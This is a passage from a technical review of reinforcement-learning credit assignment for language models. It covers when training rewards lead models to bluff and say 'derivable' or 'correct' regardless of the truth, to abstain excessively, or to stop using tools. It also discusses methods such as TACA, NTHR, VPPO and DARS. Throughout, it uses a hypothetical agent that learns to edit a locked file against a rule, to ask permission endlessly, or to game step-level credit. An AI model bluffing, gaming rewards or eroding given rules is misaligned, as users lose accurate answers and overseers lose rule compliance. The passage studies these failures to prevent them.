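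On the easier puzzles, with pr/b at 0.95 before training, honesty in all four checked runs fell to low points between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. All four random-pay runs ended at 0% or 1%. In the checked runs, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised pr/b to about 1.06. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that only about 1 point of a 12-point gain in success rate during training came from the model limiting its attempts to easier puzzles.

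The checker prevented collapse only near the threshold. At 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, and at 0.80 and below every run on these puzzles collapsed. On the harder puzzles at 0.92, three checked runs ended between 20% and 47% honest, while three runs with random rewards ended at almost zero. Before those runs finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a forecast from a simulation of the race that gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. Both code models collapsed at 0.95 despite the checker, though there was only one run of each.

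Above a ratio of 1, no run in any of the seven combinations ended collapsed. Some of the code runs were still far from honest when they stopped, however:

| pr/b | Qwen: buggy programs called buggy | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: buggy programs called buggy | Phi: correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
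| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

The figures are from step 100, except for Phi's run at a ratio of 1.25, which lasted 200 steps. In the Qwen model's run at 1.25, it no longer labeled any buggy program as buggy by step 30, and it began to recover only after step 60. A developer who ended the run at step 30 would have seen the same complete collapse as at 0.95 and might have concluded that the reward taught bluffing.

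To test whether correct programs caused the initial drop, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model at 1.25 on buggy programs alone. After 10 steps, it called 92% of new buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. By step 30, however, it also called every correct program buggy, so the correct programs had both pulled the model towards bluffing and kept it accurate.

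That trade-off limits how much a developer can usefully reward honesty. At a ratio of 3, both code models called only about half of the correct programs correct. The coupling works in both directions, so strongly training a model to answer "buggy" on buggy programs also makes it more likely to give that answer on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated from the measured couplings that this effect would begin to dominate at a ratio of about 2.2, between their runs at 2 and 3.

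Even the best ratio in the table improved the models' judgement very little. At a ratio of 2, the average of the two accuracies rose from 73% before training to 76.5% for the Qwen model, and from 69.5% to 72% for Phi. At a ratio of 3, the averages were 69% and 69.5%. Raising the ratio from 1.25 to 3 mostly changed which verdict the models preferred, rather than how well they told the programs apart.

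The abstention runs approximately followed Chow's rule. The model's starting accuracy was 0.70, so answering should earn more reward on average than abstaining as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is below 2.34. With penalties below that threshold, the model kept answering nearly everything. With a penalty of about 2.9, slightly above the threshold, it still answered 94% of problems at the end of training, because its accuracy had passed the 75% needed to justify answering at that penalty. With a penalty of about 9.4, it said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

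### Paying generously and then cutting

If p rises during training, a developer can start with a high reward for honest attempts and lower it as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov propose training with pr/b above 1 and cutting the reward only when pr/b would stay above 1 at the model's current success rate.

On the easier puzzles, they first trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, and its success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward r to a level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95 but gave the improved model a ratio of 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep drop seen in runs that used the lower reward from the start. Bluffs returned after the cut, reaching about 8% of answers on underivable puzzles, but most groups containing both kinds of answer favoured the honest attempts, and bluffs became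 rare again.

The benefit was larger on the harder puzzles. On those puzzles, the generous phase rewarded only answers with a valid proof or list, so an unproved "derivable" received nothing. Three runs that switched to the lower reward after 200 steps of this phase never fell below 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. Three runs that began at the lower reward ended between 20% and 47%. The models with a generous phase also trained for more steps in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order of the rewards.

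A generous phase with random rewards left p at 0.76. After the cut, that model fell to 29% honest, then recovered to 83% under the checker. So the proposed criterion may be stricter than necessary, and the generous phase may help partly by settling the model's verdicts on derivable puzzles, which removes the pull κ.

Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try the schedule on code. The logic experiment also shows a simpler solution for tasks where a program can check both verdicts, which is to reward either verdict only when it comes with proof. Honesty stayed at or above 90% throughout the runs that did this.

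### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that labels every puzzle derivable might have lost the ability to distinguish derivable puzzles from those that aren't. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input. They fitted it before reinforcement learning and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models from the easier puzzles.

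The probe still ranked a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable. Training had moved the underivable puzzles' scores towards "derivable" without erasing the difference between the two kinds. Bottman and Oblomkov call the false answers bluffs because the models had kept the information needed for a correct verdict.

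This is good evidence that the collapse didn't destroy the model's knowledge. It is weaker evidence about what the model was doing when it answered, because a probe can find information that a network no longer uses for its output. The probe was also less reliable on the harder puzzles, where it was 90% accurate even before training.

A collapsed model doesn't easily return to honesty, even if it still has this information, because GRPO makes no update when all eight answers are bluffs. A KL penalty towards the original model also helps little. In the formula for the locked file, the factor p(1 − p) multiplies both the penalty and the reward difference, so both vanish when the model nearly always makes the same choice. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove this for models that learn to abstain too often. They found that within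 ten training steps, a penalty for wrong answers could stop a model from answering questions it could still solve.

### How much weight the threshold can bear

*Honesty Is a Race* is a recent preprint, and its code and data are due with a later version. The largest model has 3.8 billion parameters, and no run lasted more than 200 steps. Every code result comes from a single run, as do many of the results that mark the ends of the threshold ranges. For the code models, the runs only narrow the threshold to between 0.95 and 2. The results therefore support the rule that runs above 1 don't end collapsed better than they support any exact threshold.

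The rewards are also artificial. On the code task, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded the answer "correct" without running the hidden tests to check it, so that every buggy program stood for one that a real test suite misses. A real test suite would miss only some bugs, so a bluff would sometimes fail and b would be lower on average. Proposition 1 is an approximation for small steps and replaces the couplings between individual programs with averages. It predicts the direction of a step better than the timing of a recovery. On the puzzles, recovery came 4 to 8 steps later than predicted.

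The threshold also depends on how advantages are computed. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, would lower the threshold on the easier puzzles from a pr/b of about 1 to 0.77, the point where r equals b. The division enlarges small differences in reward, as it does with partial credit for editing the locked file, but here that favours honesty. When b is 0.60 and r is 0.62, the honest verdict gets a total credit of +3.46 in a group of two bluffs and six successful attempts, but −0.61 if one of the six fails. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't train with the division, so this prediction is untested.

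When a model can abstain, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the penalty λ that the developer chose for wrong answers. If one of eight samples answers and the others abstain, the answer's advantage is +2.65 when it is right and −2.65 when it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the confidence threshold for answering moves from λ/(1 + λ) to one half. With a penalty of 4.5, a model following Chow's rule would answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but training would encourage answers from 50% upwards.

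### How far an honest attempt resembles keeping a rule

The locked-file agent faces the same kind of choice as the model that judges programs, and its equivalent of pr/b is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. It could still keep the rule if it learned quickly enough to pass the tests without touching the file. But its success rate without touching the file would have to rise from 0.3 to above 0.7 while training makes it keep the lock less and less often. In the logic puzzles, a gain of about 0.1 in the success rate was enough only in runs where the ratio began at 0.93 or 0.95. A rule that more than halves the chance of success would probably erode long before the agent learned to succeed as often by following it as by breaking it.

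A request for permission fits this comparison less well, because often no amount of skill would get it rewarded. If the scoring program gives 0 whenever the agent stops to ask, practice can't raise that score, however sensible the request. When an honest attempt produces a valid counterexample, the checker can verify it and reward it. To reward requests similarly, the developer would need some way to score whether asking was right.

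When the rule-following action is to abstain or take a safe fallback, it can carry a guaranteed reward, and training can then produce too much of it. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a small agent in a maze where reaching the goal earned 1 and retreating to an easily reached safe square earned 0.4. Under both GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE, the agent soon retreated every time. With leave-one-out REINFORCE, the agent almost stopped retreating when the reward for it was 0.1, and stopped attempting the maze at every reward they tried from 0.3 upwards.

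Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison explains the direction of this collapse and of the search agent's, which learned to refuse almost every question. Arora and colleagues attribute the agent's failure to recover to the same vanishing update that keeps a collapsed model bluffing. Their method instead maximizes a weighted sum of the log probability of succeeding and the log probability of avoiding an error, so training still pushes the model towards success when success is rare. On AIME competition problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

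Rewards from other situations probably make many rules harder to teach. A coding agent earns reward for legitimately editing files in most of its tasks, just as the model earns reward for calling correct programs correct. Some of that push towards editing could carry over to locked files, so training would need a larger reward to make the agent leave them alone. The carryover may be weaker here, because the prompt states that a file must not be edited, while the model has to find a bug itself. No one has measured it for instructions of this kind. If it is strong, a large reward for asking permission before editing locked files would also make the agent ask about files it is free to edit.

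## Sound tool calls inside failed attempts

An agent may be right to ask for permission or run a safety check and still fail the task because of a later, unrelated mistake. The best measurements of how training affects such steps come from tool calls. A model that solves mathematics problems by running Python code can write a correct program, misread its output and give a wrong answer. An outcome reward then penalizes the program along with the misreading.

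None of the experiments below involved a rule, so applying their results to permission requests or safety checks is an analogy. Tool calls also differ from most rule-following actions in that an agent may make several in one attempt, and makes more when things go wrong.

### Adding up the credit for tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies MT-GRPO, a version of GRPO for tasks with several turns. Each turn is a stretch of the model's own text that ends in a tool call or an answer. An attempt with four turns counts four times in the group's mean and standard deviation, but all tokens in an attempt still share one advantage.

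To find out whether training rewards or penalizes tool calls on balance, the researchers add up the advantages of all the tokens that form tool calls and divide by the number of tokens in the group. With rewards of 1 and 0, the total credit is

C = (Mσ / N) (m₊ − m₋)

M is the number of turns in the group, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward, counting each turn once. The average number of tool-call tokens per turn is m₊ in successful attempts and m₋ in failed ones. In a group with both outcomes, M, σ and N are all positive, so the sign of the total depends only on the bracket. The total is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, on average, than successful ones, even if most attempts succeed.

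Suppose six of eight attempts succeed. The successful attempts each make one tool call before answering, and the two failed attempts each make three. Every call is 60 tokens long, and every turn is 200 tokens long.

| | Each of 6 successes | Each of 2 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2 | 4 |
| Tool-call tokens | 60 | 180 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 30 | 45 |
| Advantage of every token | +0.82 | −1.22 |
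| Credit for tool-call tokens | +49 | −220 |

The six successes contribute +294 and the two failures −441, for a total of −147. Dividing by the 4,000 tokens in the group gives −0.037. The formula gives the same result, with M = 20, σ = 0.49 and the bracketed term equal to −15.

If the trainer counts each attempt once in the mean, as ordinary GRPO does, the sign depends instead on the number of tool-call tokens per attempt. Each success has 60 and each failure has 180, and the total falls to −0.104.

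The formula works for any set of tokens, so it also applies to a permission request. Suppose that 30 tokens in each of the eight attempts form a single request. The request then averages 15 tokens per turn in the successes and 7.5 in the failures, so it gets a total credit of +0.018 in the same group where tool calls get −0.037. Under ordinary GRPO, the request's total is zero. Requests would therefore get negative credit, as tool calls do, only if the agent asks more often in failed attempts, for instance by asking again after every error.

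### Long failures and repeated calls

Like DAPO, MT-GRPO weights all tokens equally, so longer failed attempts contribute more negative credit. The researchers measured this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 500 steps on competition mathematics. They calculated each batch's total tool credit with all tokens weighted equally, then with all attempts weighted equally. The total was negative in 80.8% of batches with token weighting and in 8.2% with attempt weighting. In 73.6% of batches, it was positive with attempt weighting but negative with token weighting.

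Weighting attempts equally also reverses the sign of the tool credit in the example group, from −0.037 to +0.023. But this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of token averaging, because the advantages still come from a mean taken over turns. When failures have more turns, that mean is lower than the share of attempts that succeed, so weighting attempts equally gives the group's text as a whole a positive total, +0.31 in the example. Tool calls make up 18% of the tokens but get only 7.5% of that credit. If the trainer also computed the advantages from a mean that counts each attempt once, the tool total would be −0.032, and token averaging would no longer reverse its sign.

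Failed calls also lead to more calls. At the end of the same training run, the agent called a tool again in 11.9% of cases when its first call had worked and 89.4% when it had produced an error or timed out. In a separate comparison on the MATH problem set, the 3-billion-parameter model's retry rate was 61% in attempts that ended with a wrong answer and 36% in successful ones. Three other models also had higher retry rates in failed attempts.

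If the final answer is wrong, the original error and every retry get the same negative advantage, including a retry that fixed the error. Each retry also lengthens the attempt, which increases the attempt's weight under token averaging.

### Whether the agent stops calling tools

A negative total doesn't necessarily mean that tool calls become less likely, because the total adds up advantages without accounting for what else the agent could have done at the same point.

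Suppose an agent's first call has failed, and it retries 90% of the time and otherwise answers immediately. Its chance of success is 0.1 either way and the baseline is 0.5, so retries get a total advantage of −0.36 and immediate answers get −0.04. But the expected update on the "retry" logit is zero, as it was for the non-binding rule under REINFORCE. If retrying raises the chance of success to 0.2, the total for retries is still negative, at −0.27, but the expected update is +0.009, so retries become more common.

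Tool calls can have a negative total just because the agent makes many of them when it is likely to fail anyway. In this environment, the total for the markers that open each call was almost certain to be negative, because every attempt ended with exactly one turn without a call. Longer attempts therefore had more calls per turn, and the failed attempts were longer.

The total also counts all tokens equally. Once a call has begun, some of its tokens are nearly certain, and a penalty hardly changes their probabilities.

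The training run itself gives little sign that the agent learned to avoid tools:

| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used a tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per successful attempt | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per failed attempt | 1.13 | 2.03 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn, successes minus failures | −24 | −122 |

Accuracy on test problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% scored by a reference model without tools. So the agent kept using tools but became worse at it.

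Negative tool credit may have contributed to this decline, but the totals can't establish that. Working and broken calls in the same failed attempt get the same negative credit, so the totals don't explain why working calls should become rarer. The decline could also have made the totals more negative, because an agent that starts writing worse code for some other reason will retry more and make more tool calls in its failed attempts. These explanations are hard to separate with one training run.

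Tool use did almost disappear in another experiment from *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with ReTool, an earlier method for teaching models to use tools. Over the first 100 steps, only 1.5% of the model's attempts contained a tool call. Its lower success rate with tools could explain this without reference to total credit. Before training, prompting the model to use tools had cut its average accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5%. Answering directly probably earned more reward at first, so training would have favoured it, just as it favoured guessing over "I don't know".

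### Correcting the credit for tool calls

The researchers' remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), adds three components to MT-GRPO.

Advantage Projection calculates the average advantage of all tool-call tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it adds the same amount to each token to bring the average to zero. In the group of eight, the average is −0.20, so the tool calls in successful attempts go from +0.82 to +1.02 and those in failed attempts from −1.22 to −1.02. A sound call in a failed attempt therefore keeps most of its negative advantage.

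Decision Contrast compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered directly. It reduces the difference when either kind of attempt is rare, then adds it to the advantage of the marker that opens a tool call and subtracts it from the advantage of the marker that opens a direct answer. If every attempt in the group used a tool, it leaves the advantages unchanged.

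Supervised Replay stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them in later steps.

Advantage Projection amounts to a bonus for calling tools, because it raises the advantage of the calls but not of the alternatives. For the agent that succeeds 10% of the time whether it retries or not, adding 0.4 to the advantage of retries alone would change the expected update on the "retry" logit from zero to +0.036. A similar correction for permission requests would favour asking even when asking didn't affect success. A developer might want that, but they would be choosing to promote requests, not merely correcting an error.

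TACA achieved higher average accuracy than MT-GRPO on six mathematics tests for all four models in the study. The gains were 4.6 percentage points for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 3.6 for the 3-billion one, 3.4 for the 7-billion one, and 1.6 for a small Llama model. The smallest Qwen model's success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, also rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from correcting the negative credit. The researchers removed one component at a time from the 1.5-billion-parameter version:

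| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| MT-GRPO | 28.6% |
| TACA without Supervised Replay | 30.2% |
| TACA without Advantage Projection | 30.3% |
| TACA without Decision Contrast | 30.6% |
| Full TACA | 33.2% |

No run used Advantage Projection alone. The version without replay, which includes both advantage corrections, scored 1.6 points higher than MT-GRPO, about a third of the full 4.6-point improvement. Removing any one component lowered the score by about 3 points. These losses add up to much more than 4.6 points, so the components seem to depend on each other. All the training runs used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

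### How blame reaches successful attempts

Penalizing a failed attempt affects the steps inside it, but can also lower the probability of a different attempt that succeeded, because similar text uses the same parameters. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this lazy likelihood displacement in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. The term covers correct responses whose probability falls or barely rises after training.

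Researchers took mathematics questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly in eight tries. For each question, they started from the original model, made a single GRPO update and measured how the log-probability of the correct responses changed. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the log-probability fell on a significant share of the questions. With two small Qwen models, it often hardly changed. When the researchers removed the penalties on incorrect responses and trained only on the correct ones, the log-probabilities usually rose much more.

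The smallest changes occurred on questions where the wrong answers were nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. A failed response listed the primes correctly but left out 29 when selecting the odd ones, so it answered 8 instead of 9. Most of its text could have appeared in a correct solution.

We can see how the effect works by considering only the network's final layer, which every position in the text shares. Suppose an update changes the probability of token y′ in one response. The change in the log-probability of token y in another response is then proportional to

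A′ × [(e − π) · (e′ − π′)] × (h · h′)

A′ is the advantage of the response containing y′. The vectors h and h′ are the network's internal representations of the text before each token, so their product measures how similar the two contexts are. The lists π and π′ contain the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and e and e′ have a 1 for the token the model wrote and 0 elsewhere. When the contexts are similar, penalizing one token lowers the probability of the other if the two tokens are the same, and usually raises it if they differ.

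Text about a rule could be affected in this way. Suppose four attempts succeed and four fail, with advantages of +1 and −1, and in all eight the agent writes that it will leave a locked file alone. The only alternative at that point is to edit the file. The probability of "leave" is 0.8 in the successes and 0.5 in the failures, where the preceding text is slightly different. Suppose also that the similarity is 1 between two successes and 0.8 between a success and a failure.

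For a "leave" in one of the successful attempts, the four successes contribute 4 × 0.08 = +0.32, and the four failures contribute −4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.64. The sum is −0.32, so the model becomes less likely to leave the file alone, even in the contexts where it did so and succeeded. The failures have more influence because the model was less certain in those attempts. If it had been nearly certain in all eight, the effect would have been close to zero.

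This example depends on all four failed attempts keeping the rule. If two had edited the file, their penalties would have made "leave" more likely and cancelled the effect of the other two. Likelihood displacement can therefore weaken a non-binding rule only through an unlucky sample. For a binding rule, it is one way the pressure spreads to other situations.

### Correct searches before wrong answers

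The effect seems to be stronger in agents that use tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They counted the first search in a failed attempt as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a search in a successful attempt. By training step 140, about 60% of failed attempts began with a correct search.

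In one pair of attempts, the agent had to name the winner of Australia's 2015 rugby league final. Both attempts used nearly the same query and retrieved the same top documents. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and got the reward, while the other answered "North Queensland" and got none. GRPO penalized the search in the failed attempt as much as the incomplete name.

As correct searches became more common in failed attempts, the log-probability of the first search fell faster than that of the next step. After about training step 120, it dropped sharply and the model began to write nonsense. In tests on models from steps 120 to 140, a single update made correct responses less likely on more than half of the questions. Without a remedy, the reward eventually fell to zero in all four Qwen models trained.

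However, the agent kept searching at a nearly constant rate while the log-probabilities fell. As in the Python experiment, it kept using its tool despite the blame. A Llama model did fail to learn to search under ordinary GRPO, but failing to learn a behavior is different from abandoning it and may have other causes.

Deng and colleagues counter the decline with an extra penalty that applies when an update makes an action in a successful attempt less likely. It acts only on the tokens whose probability fell. Training with this penalty remained stable in all four Qwen models. The 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model averaged 44.1% on seven question sets, compared with 33.6% for the best version an earlier project saved before its training collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning went from 35.0% to 48.0%.

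These results are good evidence that preventing the decline prevents the collapse. They are weaker evidence that blaming correct searches for failed attempts started it, because a penalty on falling probabilities could stabilize training that had become unstable for another reason. Other researchers have suggested one such reason, a mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

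The penalty also applies to attempts with an advantage of zero, including those in all-fail groups, so it would help preserve rule-following in tasks the agent never solves. But it protects whatever the agent did in a successful attempt, even if the agent succeeded by editing a locked file.

### Penalizing some tokens less

In the mathematics study, Deng and colleagues instead use a method called NTHR to reduce the penalty on certain tokens in failed responses. For each token, NTHR uses the final-layer calculation to estimate how much penalizing that token would lower the probability of the group's correct responses. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, it reduces or removes the penalty. In the problem about odd primes, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the reasoning.

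In single-update tests, this raised the log-probability of correct responses on every question compared with ordinary GRPO. Removing penalties from the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped much less, so the scores do identify tokens that matter. Full training runs gave these average scores on five mathematics tests:

| Model | GRPO | No penalties at all | Selective penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
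| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7% | not tested | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0% | not tested | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1% | 39.8% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9% | not tested | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but small, and some depend on very few problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the 0.8-point improvement comes from one additional correct answer on AIME, which has 30 problems. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 12.5 points on the small AMC set but scored lower on two larger ones. The single-update tests are therefore more convincing than the final scores.

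Removing all penalties lowered the average by 1.3 points in the one model where this was tried. If that holds for other models, ignoring failed attempts would protect the sound steps in them but also keep the model from learning from what went wrong.

Selective penalties spare tokens in a failed attempt when they resemble tokens in a successful one. If some successful attempts also asked for permission or left the locked file alone, the same steps would probably be penalized less in failed attempts. If the agent succeeded only when it broke the rule, those steps would have no successful example to resemble and would probably get the full penalty.

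## Rewarding the sound part of a failed attempt

A failed attempt often starts well, even when it resembles none of the successful ones. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model during mathematics training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and the correct opening made up 34% of the steps on average. GRPO penalizes these correct steps as much as the error.

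Some of these openings could have led to a right answer. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts, but when the researchers sampled 32 continuations from each correct opening, at least one reached a solution. Some of this success comes from extra sampling, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings give the model up to 1,024 tries.

### Finding the first error

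A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers have usually treated its scores as rewards to maximize, which works poorly when the scores are biased. Liu and colleagues tested a reward that mixed the average step score with the final result, and it did worse than ordinary GRPO on all three models they trained. Because this reward was a single number for each attempt, a sound step and the error after it still got the same advantage.

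Their own method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), uses the scores only to find the first error. The policy writes its solution in numbered steps. If the final answer is wrong, the process reward model scores the steps, and the first step to score below 0.8 counts as the error. Tokens before the error get a reward of α, which the researchers set to 0.5, and the remaining tokens get 0. In a correct solution, every token gets 1. The trainer averages these rewards within each attempt, then across the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

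Suppose the credited opening makes up 40% of each failed attempt in a group of eight. The average reward over a failed attempt is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If two attempts succeed, the group average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.2)/8 = 0.4, so the sound opening of a failed attempt gets an advantage of +0.1 and the rest gets −0.4. The last column gives the advantage of a failed attempt under GRPO, also without the division.

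| Successes among 8 attempts | Successful attempt | Sound opening of a failed attempt | Rest of the failed attempt | Failed attempt under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.60 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.80 | −0.75 |

When most attempts succeed, even the sound opening of a failed attempt gets a negative advantage. An optional floor raises that advantage to zero. The floor improved the average score of the instruction-tuned model from 44.0% to 44.8% but lowered the scores of the two base models.

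The first row shows that with prefix credit, a group of attempts that all fail can still change the policy. Liu and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in an idealized problem with H consecutive choices and only one correct path. Learning that path takes at least about 2^H/H attempts with outcome rewards, but a number roughly proportional to H with prefix credit. The proof assumes that the grader always recognizes a correct prefix.

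The real grader is less reliable. On 1,700 wrong solutions with known errors, it found the first error exactly in 63% of cases, and stopped too early in 25% and too late in 7%. Stopping too late is worse because it rewards a mistake, while stopping too early only shortens the credited part.

The model also learned to exploit the credit. If it split a large faulty step into many small ones, more of its text came before the error and earned α. On one algebra problem, a model trained this way wrote 26 steps. To counter this, the researchers withheld credit from the last part of the sound opening, and a model trained with this change solved the same problem in four steps.

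With that correction, VPPO scored higher than GRPO on average over eight sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

The middle column is the fairer comparison, because VPPO also drops the division. VPPO's gains there are 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two-thirds of the gain over ordinary GRPO comes from a single competition.

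### The locked file with prefix credit

VPPO's experiments covered only mathematics, but the same kind of credit could apply to the locked-file agent. If the agent reaches the file early and every failure comes from a later error that the grader finds, the decision about the file receives a reward of 0.5 in a failed attempt instead of 0.

If the rule is non-binding and the agent succeeds half the time either way, both choices earn 0.75 on average and the expected update is still zero, but the updates are less noisy. If the credited opening is again 40% of a failed attempt, the decision gets +0.4 after a success and −0.1 after a failure, instead of +0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation of the update from one episode falls from 0.20 to about 0.12, so the agent is less likely to lose the habit by chance.

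With a reward of 0.5 for failed attempts, training still weakens a rule that makes success less likely, but half as fast. Keeping the lock succeeds 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Editing succeeds 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The expected update is −0.032 instead of −0.064.

A grader that treated the edit itself as an error would help more, because failed attempts that edited the file would lose their 0.5. But editing would still earn 0.70 on average, because VPPO checks only failed attempts for errors. Training would favour keeping the lock only if α were above 0.57. In the mathematics experiments, α values from 0.3 to 0.7 worked about equally well, while 0.9 did worse than GRPO.

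### The search agent that stopped answering

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of credit on agents. A language model identified the first mistaken turn in each failed attempt, and the turns before it earned credit, with earlier turns earning more. The paper compares the results with those of GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state.

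| Task | Change with prefix credit | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks described in text | Success rose 3.2 points | Made progress through an ordered task |
| WebShop | Task score fell 42 points | Browsed without buying |
| Questions that require searching | Success fell to 0% | Gave no answer in 96% of attempts |

The steps of a household task have a fixed order, such as finding an object, picking it up and putting it somewhere, so a correct opening usually brings the agent closer to finishing. A search agent, however, can keep making sensible searches without getting closer to an answer. Searching earned credit and answering did not, so the agent learned to keep searching. Chen and colleagues ran these tests under earlier protocols and present them only as motivation for their method, so the exact changes are less informative than the agent's behaviour.

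An agent that gets credit for asking permission could learn to keep asking and never finish the task. Suppose the user has already agreed to an edit, and the agent would succeed with probability 0.3 if it tried. If another request earns 0.5 even when the attempt fails, asking again has a higher expected reward than making the edit. VPPO partly guards against this by giving no prefix credit to a failed attempt in which the grader finds no error. However, an agent that asked repeatedly and then made an obvious mistake could still get the credit.

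One remedy is to reward each piece of progress only once. In Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS), an annotator lists the conditions a task requires and marks which steps establish, break or repair them. Each step's reward is the change in overall progress, so repeating a completed step earns nothing and undoing one earns a negative reward. If the agent breaks one condition, others that depend on it count for less, but unrelated ones keep their full value. A sound request for permission could keep its credit after an unrelated coding mistake.

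Penalizing the loss of progress seems to matter. In an earlier household experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded progress without penalizing its loss. The number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 to 17.3 during training, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%.

But rewarding only new progress didn't keep the search agent answering. With DARS credit alone, its accuracy peaked at 36.9% at step 80. From step 330, it searched three times on every validation question and scored 0%. The researchers prevented this by adding reward terms for committing to an answer. With those terms alone, the agent stopped searching and scored 24.6%. With both kinds of reward, it scored 41.6%, compared with 39.5% for GiGPO. A developer who rewards requests for permission would probably also need to reward finishing the task once the user has agreed.

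DARS doesn't protect a binding rule unless the rule is one of the listed conditions. If the conditions cover only the task, an agent that edits the locked file may meet more of them and earn more reward.

### Going back to a point in a failed attempt

Another way to judge a step is to return to it and see what happens when the agent continues differently. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this idea. For each prompt, the trainer samples four ordinary attempts, sets aside one failed attempt and cuts it at some step. It then samples four continuations from there and scores them against each other. The update applies only to what the policy wrote after the cut, so the steps before it get neither credit nor blame.

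Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) cuts the attempt at a random step. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) has the model find its own first error and cuts just before it. VinePPO also samples continuations, but only to estimate the value of each step.

SRPO scored highest on seven of ten test sets with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on six of ten with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that where to cut matters. But the gains were uneven. On competition problems like those in training, the Qwen model scored 25.5% after SRPO, down from 26.0% before any training. On physics questions, it scored 45.5% after SRPO and 26.9% after GRPO, though results varied widely between training runs.

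The models often misidentified where their attempts went wrong. Samanta and colleagues compared where the OLMo model cut its failed attempts at programming problems with where a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, cut them. About half of OLMo's cuts came too late, leaving the error in the opening that all four continuations shared. At least one of the four succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the opening was sound and in 16.3% when it contained the error.

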